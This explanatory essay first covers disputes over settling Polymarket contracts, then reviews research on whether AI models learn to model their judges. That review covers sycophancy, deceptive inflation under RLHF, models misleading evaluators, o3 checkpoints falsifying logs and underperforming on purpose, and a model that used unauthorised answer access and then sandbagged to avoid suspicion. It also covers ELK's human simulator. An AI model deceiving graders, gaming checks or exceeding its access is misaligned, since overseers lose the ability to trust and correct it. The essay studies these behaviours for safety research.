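The wars in the Middle East produced several large contracts of this kind. In April 2026 traders bet more than $170 million on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the aftermath raised doubts about whether platforms could settle such contracts cleanly. Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026) describes a contract on a peace deal with Iran that stalled in June after the parties reached an interim agreement. The contract required a "permanent" peace, and traders disagreed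 about whether an interim deal could qualify. Knowing more about the negotiations would have helped a trader before the agreement, but afterwards it was more useful to know how UMA's voters had interpreted similar words.

Traders can bet on the resolver without knowing it. Garrick Wilhelm, a newcomer to Polymarket, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire, because he thought Hezbollah would never accept one. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and some traders argued that this counted, according to *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). Wilhelm's payout now depended on token holders he had not known about.

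Traders disputed a Polymarket contract about Polymarket itself, even though the company knew its own business. They bet more than $59 million on whether its US platform would launch before the end of 2025. In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that made it "live". Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that the question went to a vote.

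### Voters with bets of their own

UMA holders can vote on contracts in which they hold shares. According to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), the Wall Street Journal analysed blockchain data and found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

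Barron's found conflicts far more often. Devor took a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA voters had settled over four months. At least one voter had an active bet on 36 of them, and in every case that vote matched the bet. The difference between one in five and 36 in 50 is much too large to be chance. But the Journal counted disputes while Barron's counted completed votes, and the two may also have linked wallets to accounts differently. The true rate is therefore still uncertain.

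Someone who reads the rules as favouring "No" will naturally buy "No" and vote for it, so a vote that matches a bet doesn't prove that the bet caused the vote. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. Polymarket said that the penalty for incorrect votes gives people a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever positions they hold.

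The penalty looks weak for that purpose. A voter with $10,000 staked risks $10 by voting for the losing side. If they also hold shares that would pay $5,000, voting for their own bet is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of winning by more than 0.2 percentage points. A small holder's vote will rarely raise the chance that much, but the vote of someone with a tenth of the total might. Such a holder can also gain without changing the verdict. Anyone who owned "Yes" shares in the Trump–Xi contract could have sold them at 96 cents after the announcement on Discord, even though "No" eventually won.

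UMA places more weight on another deterrent. A corrupt verdict would destroy confidence in the token, so the voters who arranged it would lose more on their own holdings than they gained. UMA says an attacker would need 65% of all tokens. Devor put the value of all UMA tokens at about $46 million in May 2026, so 65% would be worth roughly $30 million. An attacker would have to pay more than that, because buying so many tokens would push the price up. But according to Galaxy, the ten largest holders on each side of the Strategy contract held about 120 million shares, each worth either $1 or nothing, so it is no longer obvious that an attack would cost more than it could earn.

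Bettors also try to persuade the voters, as well as predict how they will vote, according to two individual accounts in DL News. The outlet saw chat logs in which a UMA holder claimed that prominent Polymarket bettors frequently asked for votes that matched their bets. Another person told the outlet that timing was crucial, because arguments posted during voting could build momentum before opponents responded.

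One well-known voter, "Scout", admitted to regularly voting on contracts in which they held positions, and lost their place in a prominent group of UMA voters over allegations of market manipulation. Scout's defence was that voters without a conflict of interest would know nothing about the questions. That may be true of the present system, where the people with a reason to study a disputed contract are mainly those with money on it. Kalshi and Metaculus avoid having to choose between informed voters and disinterested ones by using staff to resolve questions, but traders then have to consider the staff's incentives.

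### Acting on the resolution source

When a number from an outside source decides the payout, a trader can profit by changing that number. In the clearest reported case, traders appear to have nudged bitcoin's price just before Polymarket's five-minute contracts settled. CryptoNexa reports that the researchers who found the pattern estimated it moved about $1.28 million from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders. That averages $80 per contract across about 16,000 contracts, so most people who traded would not have noticed.

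A program settles these contracts without any voters. It compares the price at the start with the price at the end, and the result is "Up" if the final price is equal or higher. Predicting the judge is therefore trivial, and traders with large positions have a reason to try to move the price instead. Polymarket's documentation describes both prices as time-weighted averages over a period, which makes a brief push less effective. If the period were 60 seconds, for example, pushing the price by $100 for three seconds would move the average by $5.

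A source can also be wrong without any trader interfering. Polymarket ran a contract on whether the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US cost-cutting body linked to Elon Musk, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The rules pointed to doge-tracker.com, which displayed a figure above $3 billion. Protos reports that the figure was based on false claims by DOGE. A trader who had investigated the real cuts would have had a more accurate estimate of them, but might have predicted the payout less accurately than someone who relied on the website.

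The same gap exists in a contract about Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified inventor, which went to a final review in December 2026 after traders challenged two proposals to resolve it as "Yes". Under its rules, the outcome depends on activity in wallets that the company Arkham identifies as Nakamoto's, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*. If Arkham has mislabelled a wallet, a trader could predict Nakamoto's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the payout.

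### What the dispute figures show about ordinary prices

Most Polymarket questions resolve without a dispute. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) used blockchain data to reconstruct the record up to November 30, 2025. It contains 184,148 requests for a verdict and 159,447 proposals, of which people disputed 1,604, or about 1%. Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the preceding 12 months. But the number of disputes is growing quickly. By mid-May 2026, traders had disputed more than 1,150 markets that year, more than in all of 2025.

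Changes to the rules are also uncommon but not negligible. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications by question creators, affecting 1,350 questions, or about 0.7% of the total. In 83% of the pairs Nechepurenko matched between clarifications and requests, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed a verdict. Polymarket's newer systems make the request when they set up a question, so people may already hold shares when the clarification appears. We can't tell from the timing whether a clarification changed the question's meaning or moved its price.

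The dispute rate is not an error rate, because some disputed proposals were correct and some wrong ones may have gone through when nobody thought it worth risking $750 to object. Nechepurenko found that the first proposal matched the final verdict more than 99.7% of the time for one group of questions that settled between September and November 2025, but the proposal and the verdict could both be wrong. To measure accuracy, someone would have to decide what each question meant and check a sample of verdicts against independent evidence.

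Counting questions also gives a contract worth a few hundred dollars the same weight as one worth hundreds of millions, so the Strategy and Iran disputes barely affect the percentages, although they involved a lot of money and attention.

Disputes are rare, which suggests that the resolver's errors have little effect on most prices. The difference between q and r can't exceed the probability that the verdict is wrong. If traders believe that one in 500 ordinary questions of some type gets a wrong verdict, the resolver's errors should shift the price of a $1 share by at most 0.2 cents. For a vaguely worded question where they see a 20% chance of a wrong verdict, the shift could be as large as 20 cents. The average distortion can therefore be small even if prices on particular questions are badly distorted. Experienced traders can often recognise those questions from the wording. The dispute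 figures alone can't identify them or show how far their prices moved, but comparing prices for the same event across platforms with different resolvers can help.

Traders' profits don't show whether they predicted the event or the resolver, either. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) discusses a test that Gomez-Cram and colleagues ran on Polymarket's trading history. They randomly reversed the direction of each account's trades 10,000 times, event by event, to see how often luck alone would produce the same profit. About 3% of accounts did well enough to count as skilled. However, the test measures skill by payouts, so someone unusually good at anticipating UMA's voters could pass it without knowing more than other traders about the events. Nechepurenko lists uncertainty about resolution criteria among the problems that no current method for detecting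 informed trading addresses.

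## Do models trained on ratings and grades learn to model the judge?

Models trained on ratings learn to give answers that look good to raters, sometimes instead of true ones. This doesn't show that they model the rater, because habits such as agreeing with people or sounding sure also raise ratings, and a model can have them without representing anyone's beliefs. Such habits could explain most of the published results on chatbots from 2023 to 2025. There is better evidence of modeling the judge in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer and which developers train largely with automated graders.

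### How training amplifies a slight preference

If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two outputs, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is usually

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%.

When developers train the policy on these scores, they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a policy with no such limit tends to find strange outputs that the reward model overrates. The policy maximises the average of

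r(y) − λ log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the policy produces output y, π₀(y) is the same probability for the starting model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy under this formula gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ).

Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and λ is 1, the optimal policy reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. If λ is 0.1, that policy favours the flattering answer by about 58 to 1. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but a weak penalty can still lead the model to give the flattering answer nearly every time when raters only slightly prefer it.

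Raters choose the output they think is better, so the reward model r learns their mistaken beliefs as well as their correct ones.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who can't see everything the model did. Someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, for example, usually hasn't read the web pages the chatbot consulted. In the analysis, the rater compares logs, forms a belief about what probably happened in each case, and prefers the log that suggests the better outcome. The preference formula stays the same, except that the value the rater expects replaces the true value. Standard RLHF doesn't account for this difference, so with unlimited data it favours the policy whose logs look best to the rater.

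Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such a policy can be worse than the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the policy's work by more on average than the best policy's work, and the policy looks better overall. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the policy's work by less on average, but the work is worse because the policy gives up something of value to look better to the rater.

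Their examples involve an assistant that installs software and a rater who reads the log. The following numbers are invented. A working installation is worth 5 points, a failure with a visible error message −2, a failure with the message hidden −4, and no attempt 0. The installation works half the time, and a success looks the same and earns the same 5 points whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. An attempt is therefore worth 1.5 points on average if the assistant leaves errors visible and 0.5 if it hides them.

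Suppose a rater who sees no mention of the software in a log thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The rater values that log at −0.4, so hiding errors appears to be worth 2.3 points on average. This is more than the open attempt appears to be worth, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. If the rater were more suspicious and put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, RLHF would train the assistant not to hide them. When Lang and colleagues simulated a version of this example, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where they had calculated it would.

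Too much suspicion causes overjustification. Suppose a finished installation is worth 5 points to the user and a skipped one is worth 0. The installation always works, the normal log doesn't mention successes, and reading a detailed log takes away 1 point. A rater who thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean the job was finished or skipped values it at 2.5 points. The same rater values the detailed log at 4, so the assistant learns to produce it, even though the silent log is really worth 5.

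Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur when the policy that scores highest under RLHF is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not tie with it, provided the same events always produce the same log. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The RLHF policy looks better than the truly optimal one but is actually worse, so this difference must be larger for the RLHF policy. That requires a larger average overestimate (deceptive inflation), a smaller average underestimate (overjustification), or both.

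Developers who know the rater's beliefs can sometimes correct for the effect of those beliefs on training, much as an operator can correct for a judge's known error rates. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had chosen the wrong action. Taking the rater's beliefs into account led to the right action in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, successful installations left the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so developers couldn't tell from the ratings how much the rater would have minded the suppression.

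The word "deceptive" here describes an effect on the rater. The proof would also apply to an assistant that had a fixed list of commands and did not know that anyone read the log.

### Agreeing with users and convincing raters

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested five chatbots and found it in all of them. The chatbots praised a piece of writing more if the user claimed to like it. They also backed down from correct answers. When a user said they didn't think an answer was right and asked whether the model was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

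Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy in about 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for training. They used a language model to label each response's features, then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors. They also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on questions where the user held a misconception. It scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This happened much less often when the correction included a helpful explanation.

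These results fit the formula for the reward signal: raters slightly favour agreement, and training amplifies that preference. But RLHF can't be the whole cause, because Sharma and colleagues found that the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and that only some kinds of sycophancy increased afterwards.

A chatbot could produce all of these results without a model of the rater, by following a rule such as "agree with any opinion the user has stated." A model of the rater would also let it anticipate unstated opinions or predict which errors a particular person would miss.

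Jiaxin Wen and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They applied RLHF to models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer, and Wen and colleagues compared their judgements with the correct ones. RLHF led people to approve more of the answers but did not make the models better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

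Although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and more coherent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests a hurried evaluator would try. Lang and colleagues cite this study as evidence of deceptive inflation in practice.

If a model's errors survive exactly the checks people make, the model may have learned to predict those checks, but selection alone could also produce this pattern. If training rewards programs that get past an evaluator, the programs that remain will have faults the evaluator doesn't notice, even if the model represents nothing about evaluators. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to change the evaluator's checks after training, tell the model about the change, and see whether its errors changed in response.

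The best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

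Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's offline tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The user trials were unlikely to catch the problem because they measured approval from the same kind of users the model had just been trained to please. A general habit of flattery is again enough to explain the episode. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings pooled many people's reactions, so a model could do well by pleasing the average user without working out what any one of them believed.

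Raters still prefer sycophantic responses. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic responses higher in quality and placed more trust in the models that gave them. Developers who train on such ratings without correcting them will keep rewarding sycophancy.

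### Models that reason about the grader

A model can exploit a flawed reward without thinking about it. Meinke gives the example of a boat-racing agent that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The boat-racing agent had no concept of a reward, so it was not reward-seeking in this sense.

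The most detailed evidence comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines checkpoints, or saved copies, from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve o3's capabilities and came before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the task's scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran the checkpoints through a set of alignment tests and used an automated monitor to look for metagaming in the written reasoning.

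In those tests, the model remarked that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of samples at the start of this part of training and 20.6% at the end, although the training included no alignment tasks. It made no such remarks on difficult engineering problems. Metagaming, the broader category that includes these remarks, rose on both the alignment tests and the engineering problems.

In one test, the model must fill in a private survey that will decide what powers it gets, then give a copy to an "AI Safety Review Board" that may object. The reasoning of a checkpoint from late in training included what to tell the board "to maximize final reward". On an impossible programming task, the model's reasoning included whether hidden tests would detect its workaround. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often, and began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever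 might be assessing it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that, in a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily during training while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. This counts against the simplest way to explain away the rise, which is that models write more as training goes on and so mention everything more often.

In another comparison, they told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would stop its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would stop it. Reasoning about the evaluation rose significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. This is evidence against a mere habit of mentioning evaluations, which would presumably have grown in both versions.

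The model's reasoning about the grader did not consistently lead to good or bad behaviour. In many of the tests, misaligned actions either became more common over training or stayed at a similarly high rate, yet the model rarely managed to cheat in its training tasks. That low rate of cheating is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that thinks hard about the grader will usually do the task properly if the grader is usually right.

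Højmark and colleagues built tests to reveal reward-seeking, and two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of the transcripts. In one example, chosen for its clarity, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number.

Højmark and colleagues also collected examples involving Anthropic's models from the system cards published with them. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would probably check and tailored its output to match. Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A habit of giving whatever scores highest doesn't easily explain this, because the model held back from the highest score to satisfy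 an imagined inspector.

A model's written reasoning about its judge is often hard to interpret. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that produced long chains of thought about what "they" would want it to think "they" wanted, and remarks that such chains permit nearly any interpretation. The chains show the model considering a judge's intentions at several levels, which takes more than a habit of agreeing, but they don't show which level determined the answer.

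Safety training affected metagaming differently across tests. Between the late o3 checkpoint and the released model, metagaming on the impossible programming task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the log test it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsified logs fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model was metagaming less or had learned to stop writing such thoughts down. On the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

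Models in ordinary use rarely reason this way in writing. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of recent coding conversations by its staff, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. A commenter objected online that released Claude models behave quite differently from the o3 checkpoints, since they often recognise a trap and act accordingly. Schoen replied that this is because Claude has had safety training, and that an earlier checkpoint left to exploit its rewards in realistic tasks would behave much like the o3 checkpoints.

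### Does the reasoning do any work?

Even if a model often writes about its grader, that writing may not be what earns the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how a trait can spread during reinforcement learning without being rewarded directly. They derive a version of the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track how selection changes the average of a trait. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and the reward, divided by the average reward.

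Suppose a model mentions its grader in 20% of its answers to some question. Those answers succeed 70% of the time, and the rest succeed 60% of the time. The covariance between mentioning the grader and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, and the average reward is 0.62. If training reproduces answers in proportion to their reward, the share that mention the grader rises by 0.016 / 0.62, or about 2.6 percentage points, in one round. After 20 rounds with the same success rates, it reaches about 85%.

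The calculation gives the same result whatever explains the higher success rate. Thinking about the grader might help the model choose a better answer. Or the model might tend to mention the grader when it double-checks its work, in which case the double-checking earns the extra reward and the mentions increase with it. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training. So even a steep rise in talk about graders isn't enough to show that the talk helps the model.

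Interventions are more informative. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic steered the model's activations to suppress it during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. If thoughts about the grader were only a by-product of careful work, suppressing them should have made little difference. This isn't conclusive, because steering can disrupt other things that the same activations encode. Counting written remarks about grading may miss much of a model's awareness of the grader. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activations found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

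Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to change what a late o3 checkpoint believed about a grader's preferences, and the model changed its behaviour to follow those preferences. Training had never rewarded the model for satisfying them, so a habit of repeating what had earned reward before can't easily explain the change.

The same standard applies to sycophancy experiments. A model that agrees with a user's stated opinion may only be copying it. But if the question and the user's opinion stay the same and the model changes its answer after learning something new about how the judge decides, it must be using a belief about the judge. Neither Sharma and colleagues' main tests nor Wen and colleagues' comparison varied what the model believed about its judge, so they leave open whether the models used such a belief.

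### Why more varied training might favour reward-seeking

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework from Apollo Research for measuring training pressures. Like the Price equation, it describes quantitatively why some traits become more common, here during reinforcement learning, but it aims to identify which pressures are responsible so that developers can address the cause. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across many of them, such as seeking reward.

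Suppose developers can run 10,000 training attempts. If they divide the attempts evenly among 10 kinds of task, each kind gets 1,000, which is plenty for a model to learn a habit that works on that kind. With 1,000 kinds of task, each gets only 10 attempts, so the model has very little practice with any habit that is useful for only one kind, while it can still improve a strategy like "work out what the grader wants and provide it" on every attempt.

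*Physics of RL*, the earlier toy model of this process, states two conditions that the argument requires. Reasoning about reward must give the model some advantage on average, and it must transfer between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do.

One commenter doubted the first condition, arguing that if reasoning about the grader depends on already being able to do each task, it is extra work, and training would do better to improve the skill directly. The toy model treats task skill and reasoning about the grader as separate, which its author admits is probably unrealistic. But the author also argues that if ordinary skills helped reward-seeking and not the other way round, reward-seeking would win out more easily. Which of them is right depends on how much a model can gain from knowing the grader. It can gain almost nothing on a sum with one correct answer, but perhaps a lot on a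 report that a language model marks against an unseen rubric.

Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user intends carries over too, so variety in the training tasks favours general strategies, including that one. The rewards favour a reward-seeker over a model that always tries to follow its user's intentions only where the grader makes predictable mistakes, as with the human simulator in ELK.

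Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that training would favour about equally, because each leads to behaviour that gets the motivation reinforced. For example, a model motivated to avoid modification might satisfy its graders as reliably as one motivated by reward. All such models would need to predict the judge during training, but they would behave differently from one another once the judge no longer had any power over them. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because techniques such as inoculation prompting may let well-intentioned models get nearly as much reward.

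The training runs examined so far don't test the prediction about variety. Reward-seeking rose during o3's training, while vigji found no such rise in Olmo 3. But the two models also differ in developer, starting point and training method, so task variety is only one possible explanation for the different results. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct experiment, which would give one model a small initial tendency to reason about reward, train copies of it on different numbers of tasks, and check whether a weaker initial tendency is enough for reward-seeking to rise when there are more tasks.

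## What is the human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge?

Most of the experiments on chatbots don't show whether the models were predicting their judges. Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) assumes that a model could predict its judge perfectly, and looks for a way to get honest answers from it anyway.

### From an instrumental policy to a human simulator

Paul Christiano worked out the problem in a series of posts in 2021. He started from the obvious approach of training a model's answers on questions that people can answer reliably. He called honest answering the intended policy. The alternative was an instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer earns a low loss, in practice by predicting what a person would say.

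In Christiano's experience, many machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected that someone would find a way to get capable models to learn the intended policy. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the approach. Christiano wanted to find the simplest case in which the approach would fail.

Besides predictable labelling errors, another reason to expect failure was that a model that already predicts people can reuse that ability to answer questions. Christiano illustrated this with invented figures, in which the model's picture of the world takes a trillion bits to describe. The instrumental policy takes another 1,000 bits, to point to the part of that picture where people write down their answers. The intended policy takes another 10,000, because it has to specify what human words mean in the model's own terms. The difference is about nine billionths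 of the total, but a learner that strictly preferred the shorter description would still choose the instrumental policy.

A later post dropped the assumption that the model already predicts people. The easiest strategy for a model with no other use for psychology might still be to predict what the cameras will show, and then what someone watching them would conclude. The ELK report, which Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published that December, focuses on this version and calls the two kinds of reporter the direct translator and the human simulator. Researchers still use these terms. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, uses them to explain how a model's answers can differ from what it represents internally.

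### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a huge number of sensors and mechanical devices. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the devices, so an AI does it:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage it expects to follow.
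2. People rate how good the predicted footage looks, and developers train another model to predict their ratings.
3. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

People can understand a simple plan, such as locking a door, but many of the plans in the search are far too complicated, so people have to judge them by the footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can get an excellent rating. This can happen even if the AI has no wish to deceive the owner, because the search ranks plans by how their results look.

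The owner could install more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a plan that is sophisticated enough might fool every camera. An owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system is also already in a bad position.

They would rather ask the predictor. If the predictor correctly predicts what the camera will show after someone tampers with it, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. An owner who asked "Is the diamond still in the room?" and got a truthful "no" could reject the plan without understanding how it worked.

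The reporter is meant to provide that answer. Developers train it on cases in which a weak AI operates the vault, so that people can tell what happened. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in obvious ways. The developers hope that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

### Two Bayes nets and one theft

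To test that hope, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second variable's probabilities depend on the first. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The people's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

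The predictor takes the earlier footage and the actions as given, and calculates probabilities for everything else, including the later footage. A person sees the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage, and calculates probabilities for the variables in the human net. The two reporters then answer the question about the diamond as follows:

Direct translator: P_M(c(s) = "in the vault" | earlier footage, actions)

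Human simulator: P_H("in the vault" | earlier footage, actions, predicted footage)

Here P_M stands for the predictor's probabilities and P_H for the person's. The predictor's description of the world is s, and the function c converts it into human terms. In this case, c finds the points that contain diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault.

Consider a thief who replaces the diamond with a perfect fake between two frames of video. (The numbers are invented.) The predictor is 99% sure of the swap, so the direct translator gives a 1% chance that the diamond is in the vault. A person starts with a 5% chance of a theft, and thinks that one theft in 100 would leave the footage looking normal. After seeing normal footage, they put the chance of a theft at

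(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0005.

The human simulator therefore gives a 99.95% chance that the diamond is in the vault. It has access to the same predictor as the direct translator but uses only the predicted footage.

The two reporters agree on the training questions. If a thief leaves the pedestal visibly empty, both report that the diamond is gone, and if no one tries to steal it, both report that it is there.

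The disagreement matters because the answers determine which plan the search picks. A plan that really protects the diamond might work 97% of the time. A plan that lets the thief make the swap scores 99.95% with the human simulator and 1% with the direct translator, so a search that uses the human simulator picks the plan that loses the diamond.

Real networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but Christiano and colleagues reply that a trustworthy training method should work however the predictor reasons, and that they see no reason why messiness would make honesty easier to train. They treat the research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a plausible case where it fails. To win, the breaker has to describe a model that understands the question and gives a clearly wrong answer despite knowing that it is wrong. A method that fails this demanding standard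 isn't guaranteed to work, but it might still work on every network anyone actually builds.

### Better labels

More attentive labellers would catch more tampering, but their labels would not rule out a human simulator, which copies the labellers' judgement. A reporter could still match the labels by simulating a more attentive person.

Christiano and colleagues consider a cleverer method, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers and then labels the case. If the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find, the operator might think of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploit flaw 9. An observer might think of flaws 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of them and conclude that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer would get the answer wrong, while the direct translator would get it right.

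But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person also gets it right, by checking all 100 flaws. It misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong. The training data therefore doesn't favor the direct translator. The two reporters diverge later, if the AI finds an attack based on physics that people don't know, such as an obscure effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. The simulator misses this attack because even a very thorough person can't check for something they have no concept of.

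Perhaps AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Another is amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such methods work and that the assistants are honest.

In their counterexample, a network learns to predict something with much less computation than people and their assistants would need to understand it. For instance, training a system to explain why a protein folds in a particular way could take far more computation than training one that only predicts its shape. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs little more computation than the untrusted AI, since developers might otherwise not use it. Under that limit, people might never catch up with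 the predictor, and a reporter could match every label by simulating the best-informed person the developers could produce. Christiano and colleagues present this gap in computation as a plausible guess, and they accept that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything a network can.

A third method, imitative generalisation, avoids the slow process of science. A computer searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions, and people then use the changed net to label cases. If the search added transistor physics and kept the idea of a diamond unchanged, people could recognise the attack on the camera's memory. But the net that predicts best may have no variable for diamonds. People could then use it to predict the footage and still not know how to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

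These methods would still be worth using, because a reporter that simulates the thorough observer would improve on the original human simulator by catching any attack that relies on one of the 100 known flaws. But the methods don't provide a training case on which only an honest reporter does well. Christiano and colleagues concluded that developers would also have to influence which reporter training finds when several fit the data, by penalising features such as complexity.

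### When the concepts don't line up

When the Alignment Research Center announced its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the right mapping "ontology identification", because an ontology is the set of things that a model of the world treats as existing. They credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with taking an interest in it long before they did. They limit the term to predictors that reason with some kind of probabilistic model, and set aside networks that run their own learning or planning processes inside. They couldn't say whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

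The standard example of a mismatch is a predictor that represents atoms while people think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but don't expect the mismatch to be so neat. A predictor might instead forecast society from principles about how ideas spread, with no reference to individual people's beliefs. The researchers worry most about networks whose internal workings don't resemble anything a person would recognise as a concept.

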